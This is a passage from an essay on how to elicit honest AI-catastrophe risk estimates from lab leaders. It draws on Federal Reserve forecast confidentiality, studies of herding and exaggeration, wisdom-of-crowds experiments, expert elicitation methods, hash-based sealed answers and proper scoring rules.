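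The Fed has published a summary of these officials' projections since 1979, according to the Federal Reserve's *Timelines of Policy Actions and Communications*. Since 2007 the officials have submitted projections for growth, unemployment and inflation four times a year. In 2012 the Fed added a chart of the interest rate that each of them thinks appropriate, which investors call the dot plot. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) gives the median for each variable, the full range, and a narrower range that leaves out the three highest and three lowest answers. In the June 2025 edition, the rates that officials favoured for the end of 2026 ranged from 2.6% to 4.1%, but the edition did not identify who gave which answer.

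Fed staff know who submitted each projection, so the projections are confidential rather than anonymous. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials*, staff publish each person's projections after five years, with random numbers in place of names. They release the key that matches numbers to names after ten years for projections made from 2007 to 2015, and after five years for those made since March 2016.

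The Fed shortened the wait before naming forecasters because it couldn't be sure of keeping the names secret for ten years. Madigan (2016), in *Proposed Change to Schedule for Release of Individually Attributed SEP Projections*, warned the committee that some participants mentioned their own number during meetings, or referred to their home district in the notes they sent with their forecasts. Others described their outlook in detail in speeches. Once enough participants had been identified, outside analysts might work out the rest by elimination, including those who had been careful. The staff didn't want to cut passages from the transcripts, so Madigan proposed releasing all the names after five years, which would at least treat everyone alike. The new rule covered only future projections. Earlier ones would stay unnamed for the promised ten years, although outsiders might still work out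 whose they were before then.

A member who doesn't submit a forecast can be identified even faster by elimination. In June 2026 the dot plot had eighteen dots instead of nineteen. Kevin Warsh, who had become chairman a few weeks earlier, confirmed that the missing dot was his and said that submitting one did not help him conduct policy (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference*, 2026). Abstaining also spared him an awkward choice, because half of the dots pointed to a rate rise that year, while President Trump had picked him expecting cuts (Saphir, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*, 2026). Warsh's review of the Fed's communications may change or end the projections. Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, thought Warsh was probably right that the dot plot is more trouble than it's worth.

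### What a delay changes

If the Fed never released the names, a forecast couldn't affect its author's reputation outside the institution. With a five-year delay, traders can't react to a named forecast while it still matters to them, but journalists and future employers eventually learn who was right. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, make this point about the transcripts of the committee's meetings, which the Fed also publishes after five years. With that delay, they expect speakers to care about their long-run reputation for expertise, and much less about moving markets. A delay therefore weakens forecasters' wish to please people who could act on the estimate now, but leaves much of their fear of damaging their reputation.

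The delay also lets readers judge a forecast by its accuracy. By the time the Federal Reserve releases the name behind an inflation forecast, actual inflation is known, so readers can compare the forecast with that instead of with colleagues' forecasts. Copying colleagues then offers less protection. But this works only if the outcome is known before the name is released. If a lab leader gave an estimate for 2036 in 2026 and the organiser published it in 2031, readers could still compare it only with the other leaders' estimates.

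### A test for herding and exaggeration

Researchers could also study the individual forecasts because the Fed eventually released them. Using the forecasts for 1992 to 1998, they could apply a test that the economists Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati published in 2006.

Suppose the other members' average forecast for inflation is 2%, and one member privately believes 3%. If her belief makes good use of her information, inflation is as likely to come in below 3% as above it. If she herds and submits 2.5%, inflation will fall short of her forecast less than half the time. If she exaggerates and submits 3.5%, it will fall short more than half the time. For a member who believes inflation will be lower than the consensus, the same reasoning applies upside down. The test combines both cases in a single number:

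S = ½ × (share of above-consensus forecasts that the outcome fell short of + share of below-consensus forecasts that the outcome exceeded)

Unbiased forecasts would produce an S of 0.5. A lower figure indicates herding, and a higher one indicates exaggeration. Suppose a committee has made 40 inflation forecasts above the consensus and 50 below it. Inflation turned out lower than predicted for 26 of the 40 high forecasts (65%) and higher than predicted for 30 of the 50 low ones (60%). S is the average of the two rates, 0.625, which suggests that members exaggerated.

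Averaging the two shares keeps a shock that affects every forecast from skewing the test. If the oil price collapses and inflation comes in below every forecast, the outcome is below all of the high forecasts and above none of the low ones. The shares are then 1 and 0, so their average, S, stays at 0.5.

Rülke and Tillmann (2010), in *Do FOMC Members Herd?*, applied the test to the eighteen members other than the chairman. Members submitted their forecasts simultaneously but could revise them after the meeting. At that time, the public saw only a summary of the forecasts.

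| S for the committee's forecasts, 1992–1998 | One quarter ahead | Three quarters ahead | Five quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Growth | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Unemployment | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way, at 90% confidence. The inflation figures are all clearly above 0.5 and the growth figures are not. Rülke and Tillmann conclude that members intentionally scattered their inflation forecasts away from the consensus and were straightforward about growth and unemployment. (The figure for unemployment one quarter ahead looks like exaggeration too, but they don't discuss it.)

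An S above 0.5 does not prove intent, because overconfidence would also produce it, as would random slips like those Clements found in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. But overconfidence and slips would probably affect growth forecasts as well, and those do not appear to show the same pattern. Something about inflation seems to have led members further from the consensus, and inflation is the forecast that most obviously supports an argument for raising or lowering rates.

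### Forecasts as arguments

A member without a vote can still use her forecast to influence the decision. If she wants higher rates, for example, forecasting high inflation gives her colleagues a reason to worry. For inflation forecasts, Rülke and Tillmann found an S of 0.64 among non-voters and 0.57 among voters. Only the non-voters' figure was clearly above 0.5, but the difference between the groups is small enough to be due to chance.

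The sizes of the voting and non-voting groups are also odd. Seven presidents lack a vote at any time, and the data cover three sets of forecasts a year for seven years, so non-voters can have made at most 147 forecasts of each variable. But Rülke and Tillmann count 236 for growth. That number would make sense if they had put all twelve presidents in the non-voting group, which would mean they compared presidents with governors.

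Tillmann (2010), in *Strategic Forecasting on the FOMC*, found that non-voters who favoured tighter policy overpredicted inflation relative to the consensus, while those who favoured looser policy underpredicted it. One would expect this pattern from people using forecasts to win an argument.

Honest disagreement about the economy could also explain why members' forecasts line up with their policy preferences, since someone who expects high inflation will want higher rates. Schultefrankenfeld (2017), in *Appropriate Monetary Policy and Forecast Disagreement at the FOMC*, found that members who voted for a higher rate than the majority also forecast higher inflation and lower unemployment. These members could vote, so they had less need to use their forecasts to argue for a policy, yet their forecasts still matched their preferences. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025)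 describes research on thousands of reasons policymakers gave for their positions, and attributes most of the disagreement to different beliefs about how the economy works.

The innocent explanation is a little harder to accept because each member is supposed to assume that the committee will follow the policy he or she thinks best. A member who wants high rates should therefore forecast the lower inflation those rates would bring. If the committee then sets lower rates than that member wanted, inflation should tend to exceed the forecast, which would push S below 0.5. Rülke and Tillmann found the opposite. The expected effect may be weak over a few quarters, though, because interest rates affect inflation slowly.

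Catastrophe estimates rest on a similar unstated assumption. A lab leader who says 10% may be assuming that the industry adopts the safeguards he or she recommends, or that it carries on as before. Two leaders with identical beliefs could give very different numbers for this reason alone, so a survey should state which policy to assume.

*Strategic behavior of Federal Open Market Committee board members* (Nakazono, 2013) compared members' forecasts with the committee's previous consensus. Governors stayed close to the consensus, while the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks moved aggressively away from it. Nakazono suggests that governors want to show Congress forecasts that fit the Fed's policy, and that presidents want to influence the committee's decision.

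The evidence for herding among governors is weaker than the evidence for exaggeration among presidents. Governors work in the same buildings in Washington, and Hansen and colleagues quote former governor Laurence Meyer's recollection that the chairman used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain his views. Governors may therefore agree because they have talked to the same people, which would be learning rather than herding. If Rülke and Tillmann's voters really were the governors, the S of 0.57 for that group is, if anything, evidence of exaggeration.

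The studies agree that at least some members placed their forecasts further from the consensus than the evidence justified, although the public didn't know who had made them. Withholding names protects forecasters from outside reactions, but it doesn't make them honest when their forecasts can sway a decision, and these members could still use theirs to influence fellow members. A survey of lab leaders would have the same problem if a government planned to act on the result, as with confidential reports to regulators. With eight respondents, a leader who wanted strict rules could raise the average by five percentage points by answering 60% instead of 20%, and nobody outside would know who had done it.

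### The transcripts of 1993

The Fed also provides a natural experiment on what people say when they expect their words to be published under their names. Since the 1970s the staff had taped the committee's meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but only after typing up nearly everything and keeping a copy. Most members learned about these transcripts only in October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and members assumed it would do the same with new ones.

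Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers can check his prediction because they can read what members said when they thought nobody outside would ever see it. The episode is also an unhelpful precedent for anyone asking lab leaders for confidential answers. Committee members had been promised nothing in writing, but they had spoken freely, believing that no record would survive, and political pressure then made their words public.

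Meade and Stasavage first used the episode in a 2008 study of voiced dissent, which means disagreeing with the chairman during the discussion. Members can voice dissent and still vote with him, and most votes are close to unanimous. Voiced dissent became less common after 1993. *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* (Calomiris and Mamaysky, 2020) adds that members relied more on prepared remarks.

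Governors almost stopped casting dissenting votes after 1993. Calomiris and Mamaysky count 208 between 1957 and 2013, only four of them after 1993. Presidents cast 241 over the whole period, including 72 in the later years. Calomiris and Mamaysky believe that governors now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. If so, publication moved some candid talk to unrecorded settings, and lab leaders also have many of these.

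A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 can mislead, though, because the economy changed and there was perhaps less to disagree about. The Fed also started announcing its decisions in February 1994, so two kinds of openness began within months of each other.

Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans to separate the effect of publication from that of the changing economy. Outsiders know less about newcomers, so newcomers have more to gain or lose from outsiders' opinions, and publication should affect them more. Suppose voiced disagreement fell by ten points among newcomers and by four among veterans. Changes in the economy should affect both groups about equally, so the researchers would attribute only the six-point difference to publication. This may understate the effect, because veterans probably became a little more careful too. The comparison also can't fully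 separate the effect of the transcripts from that of the new announcements, though the announcements don't reveal which newcomer said something foolish.

The study covered all 149 regular meetings under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006. The researchers counted how often members spoke and how many numbers they used. They also ran a program that groups words that tend to appear together into topics. With it, they measured how many topics each member covered and how much of the language was typical of dissent.

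Hansen and colleagues analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the discussion of the economy, members presented views they had prepared over several weeks, and Greenspan spoke fairly little. In the discussion of policy, he stated his preference first and the others had to react. After 1993, newcomers used more numbers and covered more topics in the economic discussion than before, relative to veterans. In the policy discussion, they spoke up less often, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. The researchers interpret the first change as better preparation and the second as conformity.

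To find out whether the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity, the researchers built an influence score similar to Google's method for ranking web pages. A member scores highly if colleagues, especially influential ones, later talk about the topics he or she raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan. The researchers infer that newcomers were bringing more useful information than before, and that the gain was at least as large as the loss.

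That conclusion depends heavily on the score, which tracks whose topics other people pick up. The score doesn't show whether the newcomers were right, or whether they had learned to raise subjects the chairman was about to discuss anyway. The finding that newcomers prepared more and disagreed less is more secure than the finding about which effect was larger.

### From the committee to the labs

Lab leaders resemble the veterans more than the newcomers, so publication in five years might worry them less than it worries their employees. But a founder may well still be running the company when the estimate appears, and would have to answer for it to investors.

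The benefit of better preparation could carry over to lab leaders, with some changes. A Fed official can prepare by studying data on jobs and prices, and readers can later see how accurate the forecast was. A leader asked about extinction has much less to study and can't expect readers to check the forecast later. The organiser could therefore ask each leader for a page of written reasons and publish it under the leader's name, since readers can spot a careless argument even when they can't check the forecast. The leaders might have their lawyers write the page, though, which would produce bland statements like Greenspan's.

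Lab leaders have less motive than committee members to sway one another with their estimates, because the committee has to agree on a single interest rate and the labs make their decisions separately. A leader who exaggerates in a survey gains little if nobody acts on the answers. Leaders would have more reason to exaggerate if the labs negotiated a joint slowdown and used their average estimate to set its length.

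Researchers could not use the S test to check whether any of this had worked. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the outcome counts as 100% or 0%. If it doesn't happen, the outcome is lower than every estimate above the consensus and higher than none of those below, so S is 0.5. If it does happen, the reverse is true and S is again 0.5. S would therefore be the same whether the leaders had all copied one another or all exaggerated wildly.

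The test requires many answers to numerical questions, such as how much computing power the largest training run will use next year. Rülke and Tillmann based each of their inflation figures on about 110 forecasts. Eight lab leaders would each have to answer fourteen questions to produce as many.

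## Sealed answers given at the same time

Withholding names limits who can later connect an answer to a leader. An organiser can also limit what leaders know about one another's answers while they write their own. If eight leaders each seal a number in an envelope and the organiser opens all eight together, nobody can adjust a number to fit the others, the way everyone after the first speaker can in a series of interviews.

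### How early speakers shape later answers

When people answer in turn, it can make sense for later ones to ignore their own evidence and follow those who went before. Economists call this an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains it with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose they are lab leaders, and an interviewer asks each in turn whether today's safety tests would catch a dangerous model. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and each leader has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each hears the earlier answers but doesn't see the evidence behind them.

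Ann's evidence points to yes, so she says yes. If Bob's evidence also points to yes, he says yes too. If his evidence points to no, it cancels out Ann's, and he tosses a coin. If Bob says yes, Carol hears two yeses. Even if her own evidence points to no, there is still a 57% chance that the right answer is yes, because Bob probably had evidence for yes as well. Carol therefore says yes whatever her evidence is. Her answer gives the fourth leader no new information, so that leader is in the same position as Carol and says yes too, as does everyone after.

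With these numbers, the group reaches the right answer about 75% of the time, hardly better than one leader answering alone. If eight leaders gave sealed answers and the organiser took the majority, tossing a coin to break a tie, the result would be right 87% of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the leaders' evidence is independent in this example, while real labs run similar tests on similar models.

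Percentages make a complete cascade less likely. Ann would say 70%, Bob would say 84% or 50%, and Carol could work out what both had seen. As Bikhchandani and colleagues explain, cascades usually don't form when people can choose any point on a scale and even a small change in their evidence moves the answer. But public catastrophe estimates tend to be round figures such as 10%, 20% or 25%, which hide small differences in evidence. Even without a cascade, an average of answers given in turn counts Ann's evidence several times, because it also influenced Bob's and Carol's answers.

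Speaking order matters most when one speaker seems better informed. If Ann's evidence were known to be slightly better than everyone else's, Bob would follow her at once, and the whole group would rely on one person's evidence. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the senior judges from swaying the others. Some courts, including the US Navy's, still vote this way. Lab leaders have no agreed order of seniority, and the most quoted of them have already spoken, but sealed answers at least mean that nobody goes first in the new round.

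### The Estimize experiment

Estimize is a website, founded in 2011, where anyone can forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) studied 2,516 of its users. About a third were finance professionals, and most of the rest were students or people in other industries. Each company's page showed the current consensus and all the individual forecasts. From the site's records, they could tell who had opened that page for more than five seconds before forecasting.

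Across 2,147 earnings announcements from 2012 to 2015, users who had looked at others' forecasts gave less weight to their own information, and their forecasts were about 0.7 cents closer to the actual earnings. But the consensus became less accurate. The median error was only 3 cents, and Da and Huang estimate that the consensus error would be almost 4 cents larger if everyone looked than if nobody did.

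An invented example shows how both can be true. A company will earn 100 cents a share, and four people forecast its earnings in turn. In the right-hand column, everyone after the first gives a forecast halfway between their own figure and the average of the forecasts so far.

| | Forecasting alone | After seeing earlier forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90 | 90 |
| Second forecaster | 96 | 93 |
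| Third forecaster | 108 | 100 |
| Fourth forecaster | 110 | 102 |
| Average individual miss | 8 | 5 |
| Consensus | 101 | 96 |
| Miss by the consensus | 1 | 4 |

The third and fourth forecasters improve because the low early forecasts pull them down towards the truth. But their high forecasts were what balanced the first one, and now the first forecaster's mistake carries through to the consensus. The general rule is:

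(error of consensus)² = average squared individual error − dispersion

Dispersion is the average squared distance between the forecasts and the consensus. Subtracting it from the individual error gives 70 − 69 = 1 in the left-hand column and 38 − 24 = 14 in the right-hand column. Seeing earlier forecasts reduced individual errors but reduced dispersion more.

People may look at other forecasts mainly when they know little themselves, so the records alone couldn't show that looking caused the difference. So in 2015 Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid the consensus and the other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had submitted their own. The researchers paired each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by a different user who could see everything. The consensus of the blind forecasts was more accurate than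 that of the others for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. Da and Huang put the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in 10,000, but a simple sign test gives about one in fifty.

In the pilot, which covered 13 of those stocks, users made a blind forecast, then saw the full page and could revise their answer. The consensus of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the consensus of the revised ones for 10 stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one.

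Blind forecasts were better more often in the pilot, but not better in total. Their ten wins add up to 3.2 cents, including a win of a hundredth of a cent for Apple. Their two losses add up to the same amount, nearly all of it from Gilead.

Estimize was persuaded anyway, writing on its blog, "We were floored by the results" (Greenbaum, 2019, *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds*). In November 2015 it began hiding other people's forecasts from all users until they had made their own. Its consensus beat Wall Street's 56.67% of the time before the experiments and 64.11% of the time in the year after the switch. The success rate rose by about nine points where ten or fewer users had made forecasts, and by about four points, which could be chance, where more than thirty had. Other things could have changed between the two periods, but this pattern is encouraging for a survey of eight people.

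Da and Huang also looked at influential users, whom they identified partly by how often others viewed their forecasts. When many of these users had already posted, people who looked at the page gave even less weight to their own information. If influential users forecast above the consensus early on, the consensus later rose. Their influence sometimes helped, since they could spread bad news quickly. But when they raised their forecasts while the company's share price was falling, the final consensus became less accurate. Da and Huang contradict themselves on whether influential users were more accurate than others. Amodei's 25% may have influenced other lab leaders in a similar way, and there is no share price to check it against.

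### Experiments with smaller or opposite effects

Seeing a consensus did less damage in a much larger experiment. For *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (2019), Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues collected about 510,000 answers to 1,000 questions, on subjects from the populations of countries to the ages of celebrities. The crowd's median answer to a numerical question was more accurate than 66% of individual answers when people answered alone, and 63% when they could see the running median. Seeing the three most recent answers, or the three most confident ones, made no significant difference.

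The exception came when the first three answers to a question happened to be poor. The crowd that saw the running consensus didn't recover, while the other crowds did. But whether seeing the consensus helped or hurt overall depends on the measure. By average percentage error, the crowd that saw it did slightly better on numerical questions than the crowd that saw nothing, 19% against 22%.

Whether people first commit to their own answer seems to matter more than whether they ever see other people's. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt argue that seeing others' votes helps a group when everyone has already voted independently, and harms it when people vote in turn. In one of their sessions, independent voting produced a correct majority on 24 of 25 questions, and voting in turn on only 17. Independent voting did better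 in every session but one, which was a tie. EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* describes their online version, in which 100 people answered each question. Later voters in that version eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but never on difficult ones.

Discussion can improve estimates when people have first answered privately. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, had students estimate 16 quantities alone, discuss each one online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and then answer again privately. The second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who answered twice without discussion didn't improve on any question. These results are mainly about individual accuracy, though, and on Estimize individuals also improved while the consensus got worse.

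A group's answers sometimes converge without becoming much more accurate. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and had them answer each question five times. Seeing other people's answers sharply reduced the spread of answers but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The students also became more confident, which seems bad for anyone relying on their advice.

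*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to find out why such results conflict. Much depended on how the first estimates were distributed. When a few were wildly high, letting some people dominate tended to help, because it kept the outliers from pulling the average up. When the first estimates were more evenly spread, the group did better if everyone had an equal say. An organiser can get some of the same protection by publishing the median, without letting anyone dominate.

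### What sealing leaves in place

Most of this evidence is about people learning from one another rather than fearing for their reputations. Da and Huang use "herding" for any weight people put on others' forecasts, even when that weight is sensible. The Zurich students sat in private cubicles and earned money only for accuracy, so they gained nothing by looking reasonable. Lab leaders do gain by looking reasonable, and in the reputational model they would move their answers towards the public prior even if everyone answered at the same time.

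The Zurich experiment contains a small hint that people may shade sealed answers when an audience will read them later. When students knew that the group would see their answers, their first answers, given before they saw anyone else's, seemed less widely spread than usual. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the students may have expected to feel uneasy if they were far from the others. The difference came mainly from the questions about crime, so it may not mean much.

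Lab leaders also know one another's past numbers, which can still influence their sealed answers. Sealing may still help. On Estimize, blind forecasts did somewhat better even though the blind page showed Wall Street's consensus. But those forecasters had new information every quarter. Leaders whose private evidence hasn't changed since their last interview would probably write down the same number.

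An organiser could partly avoid this problem by asking a question that no leader has answered in public, such as the probability that AI kills at least a billion people by 2036. The leaders would still know each other's vaguer estimates, but would have no exact figure to copy. The organiser should also leave little time between announcing the question and collecting the answers, because the leaders could otherwise phone one another.

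Sealing may also reduce exaggeration. Da and Huang found that forecasts on Estimize were usually closer together when people could see one another's. For some stocks with fewer than 15 forecasters, however, they were further apart, perhaps because it is easier to stand out in a small group. In a sealed round, a leader who wants to give the highest or lowest estimate can't tell what number that would take.

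### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Organisers of expert elicitation often want both independent answers and discussion, so they have the experts answer privately first and let them respond to one another afterwards. Three well-known procedures do this in different ways.

| | First answers | What experts see next | Names | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Private questionnaires | A summary, the individual answers or the reasons for them | Hidden from the other experts | Average or median of the last round |
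| IDEA | Private estimates with a range | Everyone's estimates, followed by discussion | Code names on the estimates | Average of the second private estimates |
| SHELF | Private judgements of the range and likely values | Everyone's judgements, in a meeting | The group can usually tell whose is whose | One set of probabilities that the group agrees on |

In Delphi, the experts don't have to meet. A moderator collects their answers, sends back what the others said and invites revisions, sometimes for several rounds. Its users call the method anonymous, but the moderator normally knows who wrote what, so it is confidential in the sense used here. Gürçay and colleagues cite research in which people became more accurate when the moderator sent back statistics or arguments than when they received no feedback.

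Hiding names doesn't stop people from following one another. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a laboratory test of a Delphi-style method in which participants learned very little about each other. They still influenced one another substantially, even on questions of pure logic. Most of the learning came from people who admitted to being undecided, and groups did badly on questions that people tend to get wrong with confidence. Few lab leaders may admit to being undecided, and the risk of catastrophe may well be a question that people tend to get wrong with confidence.

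IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Researchers in Melbourne developed it for ecological and security questions, where data are often scarce. Experts first answer privately. They then compare their estimates and reasons, without the facilitator pressing them to agree, and answer privately again. In a test published in 2018, 76 people in eight groups predicted 14 events and conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers could later check their answers. The second round improved both individual and group estimates, in part because discussion revealed that people had read the questions differently. Lab leaders would need that discussion even more than the reef experts did, because their public estimates refer to different disasters.

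SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is the riskiest of the three for people who worry about how they look. After the private round, the experts meet and agree on the probabilities that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion. This lets them reach agreement without giving up their own opinions, but everyone in the room can see who is holding out. A chief executive might find it hard to argue for a 40% chance of catastrophe in front of seven rivals.

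Researchers have not settled whether experts should exchange only numbers or talk freely. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) attributes the contradictory findings to the assumption that one form of communication must always be better. In either case, an organiser should keep the first sealed answers as well as the last ones. Readers could then see whether the answers moved closer together between rounds and look for a reason in what the leaders said. If the leaders agreed more but gave no new reasons, conformity would be the more likely explanation.

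### Experts on disasters nobody had seen

The Delphi method began in the early 1950s, when researchers at RAND, an American military think tank, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds, the highest was only about twice the lowest. The answers had converged, but because no such attack has happened, nobody knows whether they had also become more accurate.

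The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a different order in a 1990 study of severe accidents at five American power plants. Its experts spent months on their own analyses and presented them to one another. Interviewers then asked each expert privately for probabilities, which the study averaged. This lets experts learn from each other's evidence without hearing each other's final numbers before giving their own. It could suit labs that are willing to share test results, though a confident presentation can reveal the presenter's likely estimate.

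The closest precedent for catastrophe estimates suggests that discussion may change them very little. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some of them experts and others forecasters with strong records, to estimate the risk of human extinction. They answered alone first, then argued in teams for months. The AI experts and the forecasters hardly converged, and at the end their median probabilities that AI would cause extinction by 2100 were 3% and 0.38% respectively.

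This result suggests that later rounds don't always produce conformity. But it isn't much evidence of learning, because we would normally expect two groups that share their information and reasons for months to end up closer together. The result also may not apply to lab leaders, since most of the participants didn't run companies whose investors were waiting for the answer.

### Sealing a number with a hash

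Paper envelopes work only if the leaders trust whoever holds them. Leaders of rival companies might not, since an organiser could open an envelope early and tell a friend what was in it. A digital commitment lets each leader keep their number private and still prove later that it hasn't changed.

It uses a hash function, a public recipe that turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters. The same text always produces the same hash, and the smallest change to the text produces a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text, or find a second text with the same hash. A leader would proceed as follows:

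1. Write down the estimate and add a long random string.
2. Hash the two together, publish the hash, and keep the estimate and the string secret.
3. Once every leader has published a hash, reveal the estimate and the string.

Anyone can then hash the revealed text and check that the result matches what the leader published.

Without the random string, a rival could instantly uncover the sealed estimate by hashing all 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matched. Allowing one decimal place would barely help, because there would still be only 1,001 possibilities. If the leader adds 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, the rival has to guess the string as well as the number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would take around ten trillion years to get through them all.

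The organiser has to fix the format of the estimates, or a leader could cheat even with a secure hash. Suppose a leader hashes "10" followed by a string beginning "7f3". The leader could later claim that the estimate was "1" and the string began "07f3", because both versions produce the same text, "107f3". Writing every estimate with three digits, as in 010, removes the ambiguity.

A leader could also copy without knowing the number, by publishing a rival's hash as his or her own. When the rival revealed the estimate and the string, the copier would reveal the same pair, and it would match. To prevent this, each leader can include his or her own name in the text before hashing it, so that a copied hash would match only a text with the rival's name in it.

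No format can force a leader to reveal a sealed estimate. Someone has to go last, and a leader who sealed 2% and has seen seven rivals reveal figures around 20% may claim to have lost the file. Each leader could leave a copy with a trustee who publishes it if the leader doesn't, but then the leaders have to trust someone again. With only eight respondents, having an accounting firm collect sealed envelopes might work nearly as well.

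### What to reveal afterwards

Sealing the answers keeps leaders from seeing one another's estimates before they give their own. The organiser still has to tell them beforehand who will learn the answers, because that affects what they write.

| What comes out | What the public learns | Which pressures remain |
|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | Who said what | Fear for reputation and the wish to please |
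| The set of numbers | How far the leaders disagree | The same pressures, weakened unless readers can guess the names |
| Nothing | Only that the leaders answered | Mainly fear of a leak or a court order |

If the organiser publishes the answers with names, readers can compare each leader's answer with later statements and hold the leader to it. But other leaders can also read the published answers, so sealing prevents copying only within the round.

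To keep names out of the published results, the leaders can send their estimates and random strings to the organiser, who checks them against the published hashes and lists only the estimates, from lowest to highest. The survey is then confidential, and secure computation could do part of the organiser's work without anyone seeing the individual answers. Readers could see how widely the estimates vary, but because the survey is so small, they could also guess who gave some of them.

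If nobody ever reveals their answers, leaders have the least to fear, but the public learns nothing about the risk. A leader could still use the hash to prove years later what he or she had believed in 2026, but leaders would mostly do so when it flattered them. One who had sealed 40% while telling investors 5% would have a strong reason to delete the random string, and without it nobody could prove which answer had been sealed.

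## Scoring leaders on forecasts that can be checked

A leader who writes a sealed answer can't copy a rival's answer from the same round, but still gains nothing by being honest. An organiser could reward honesty by comparing forecasts with what later happens and paying or publicly crediting leaders for accuracy. The questions must be resolvable, meaning everybody will know the answer by a set date. The organiser also needs a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives leaders their best expected score when they state their true beliefs.

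### What shading would cost

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The forecaster states a probability q. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty is the squared distance between the two:

penalty = (q − outcome)²

Suppose a leader believes the probability is p but reports q. The leader expects a penalty of (1 − q)² with probability p, and of q² with probability 1 − p:

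expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term depends only on the belief, so no report can change it. The other term, (q − p)², is the extra penalty for reporting something other than the belief. It is zero only when q equals p, so the score is proper.

A leader who believes the probability is 25% and reports 25% expects a penalty of 0.1875. Reporting 10% instead raises the expected penalty by 0.0225, to 0.21. If the organiser pays each leader $1 million minus the penalty times $1 million, this understatement costs the leader $22,500 on average. A founder with $5 billion of shares would lose $50,000 if the share price fell by 0.001%.

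Small understatements cost even less, because the cost grows with the square of the distance from the leader's real estimate. On the same stake, understating by one percentage point costs $100 and understating by five costs $2,500. If calmer investors are worth $1,000 to a leader for every point taken off the estimate, the leader profits most by understating by five points. At $3,000 a point, the most profitable understatement is fifteen points, from 25% to 10%. Multiplying the stake by ten would cut these understatements to a tenth of their size.

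The Brier score gives leaders especially little incentive to be accurate about rare events. At $1 million per unit of penalty, a leader who believes 1% but reports 0.1% understates the risk tenfold and loses only $81 on average. Under the logarithmic score, which is also proper, the average loss would be about $14,000. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A leader who says 0% therefore incurs an infinite penalty if the event happens, so an organiser would have to forbid answers of exactly zero.

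The US intelligence agencies' research arm used Brier's original formula in a large forecasting tournament, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. That formula also counts the error in the implied probability of "no", which would double the Brier figures above. Each year, the winning team picked the most accurate 2% of its volunteers and called them superforecasters.

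### When nobody is left to keep score

If humanity survives, the organiser can charge a leader the penalty q² for having predicted extinction. If humanity doesn't survive, there is no organiser. The only penalty a leader can expect to pay is therefore:

expected penalty = (1 − p)q²

If a forecast of extinction is scored only in worlds that survive, the lowest and best score comes from setting q, the reported probability, to zero, whatever the leader believes. Even someone who thought extinction 90% likely would do best by reporting 0%. Scoring this way amounts to asking how likely extinction is given that it doesn't happen, and the correct answer to that is zero.

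A disaster with survivors causes a milder version of the problem. Let s be the chance that somebody would still be keeping score and paying out after the disaster. The best report is then:

q = ps / (ps + 1 − p)

| Chance that scoring survives the disaster | Best report for a leader who believes 25% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 0% | 0% |

An organiser who knew s could calculate a leader's belief from their report. But s is a guess about the state of the world after a billion deaths, and each leader would guess differently. Some bets have one side pay in advance, which helps with the missing payout, but there would still be no one to judge the bet.

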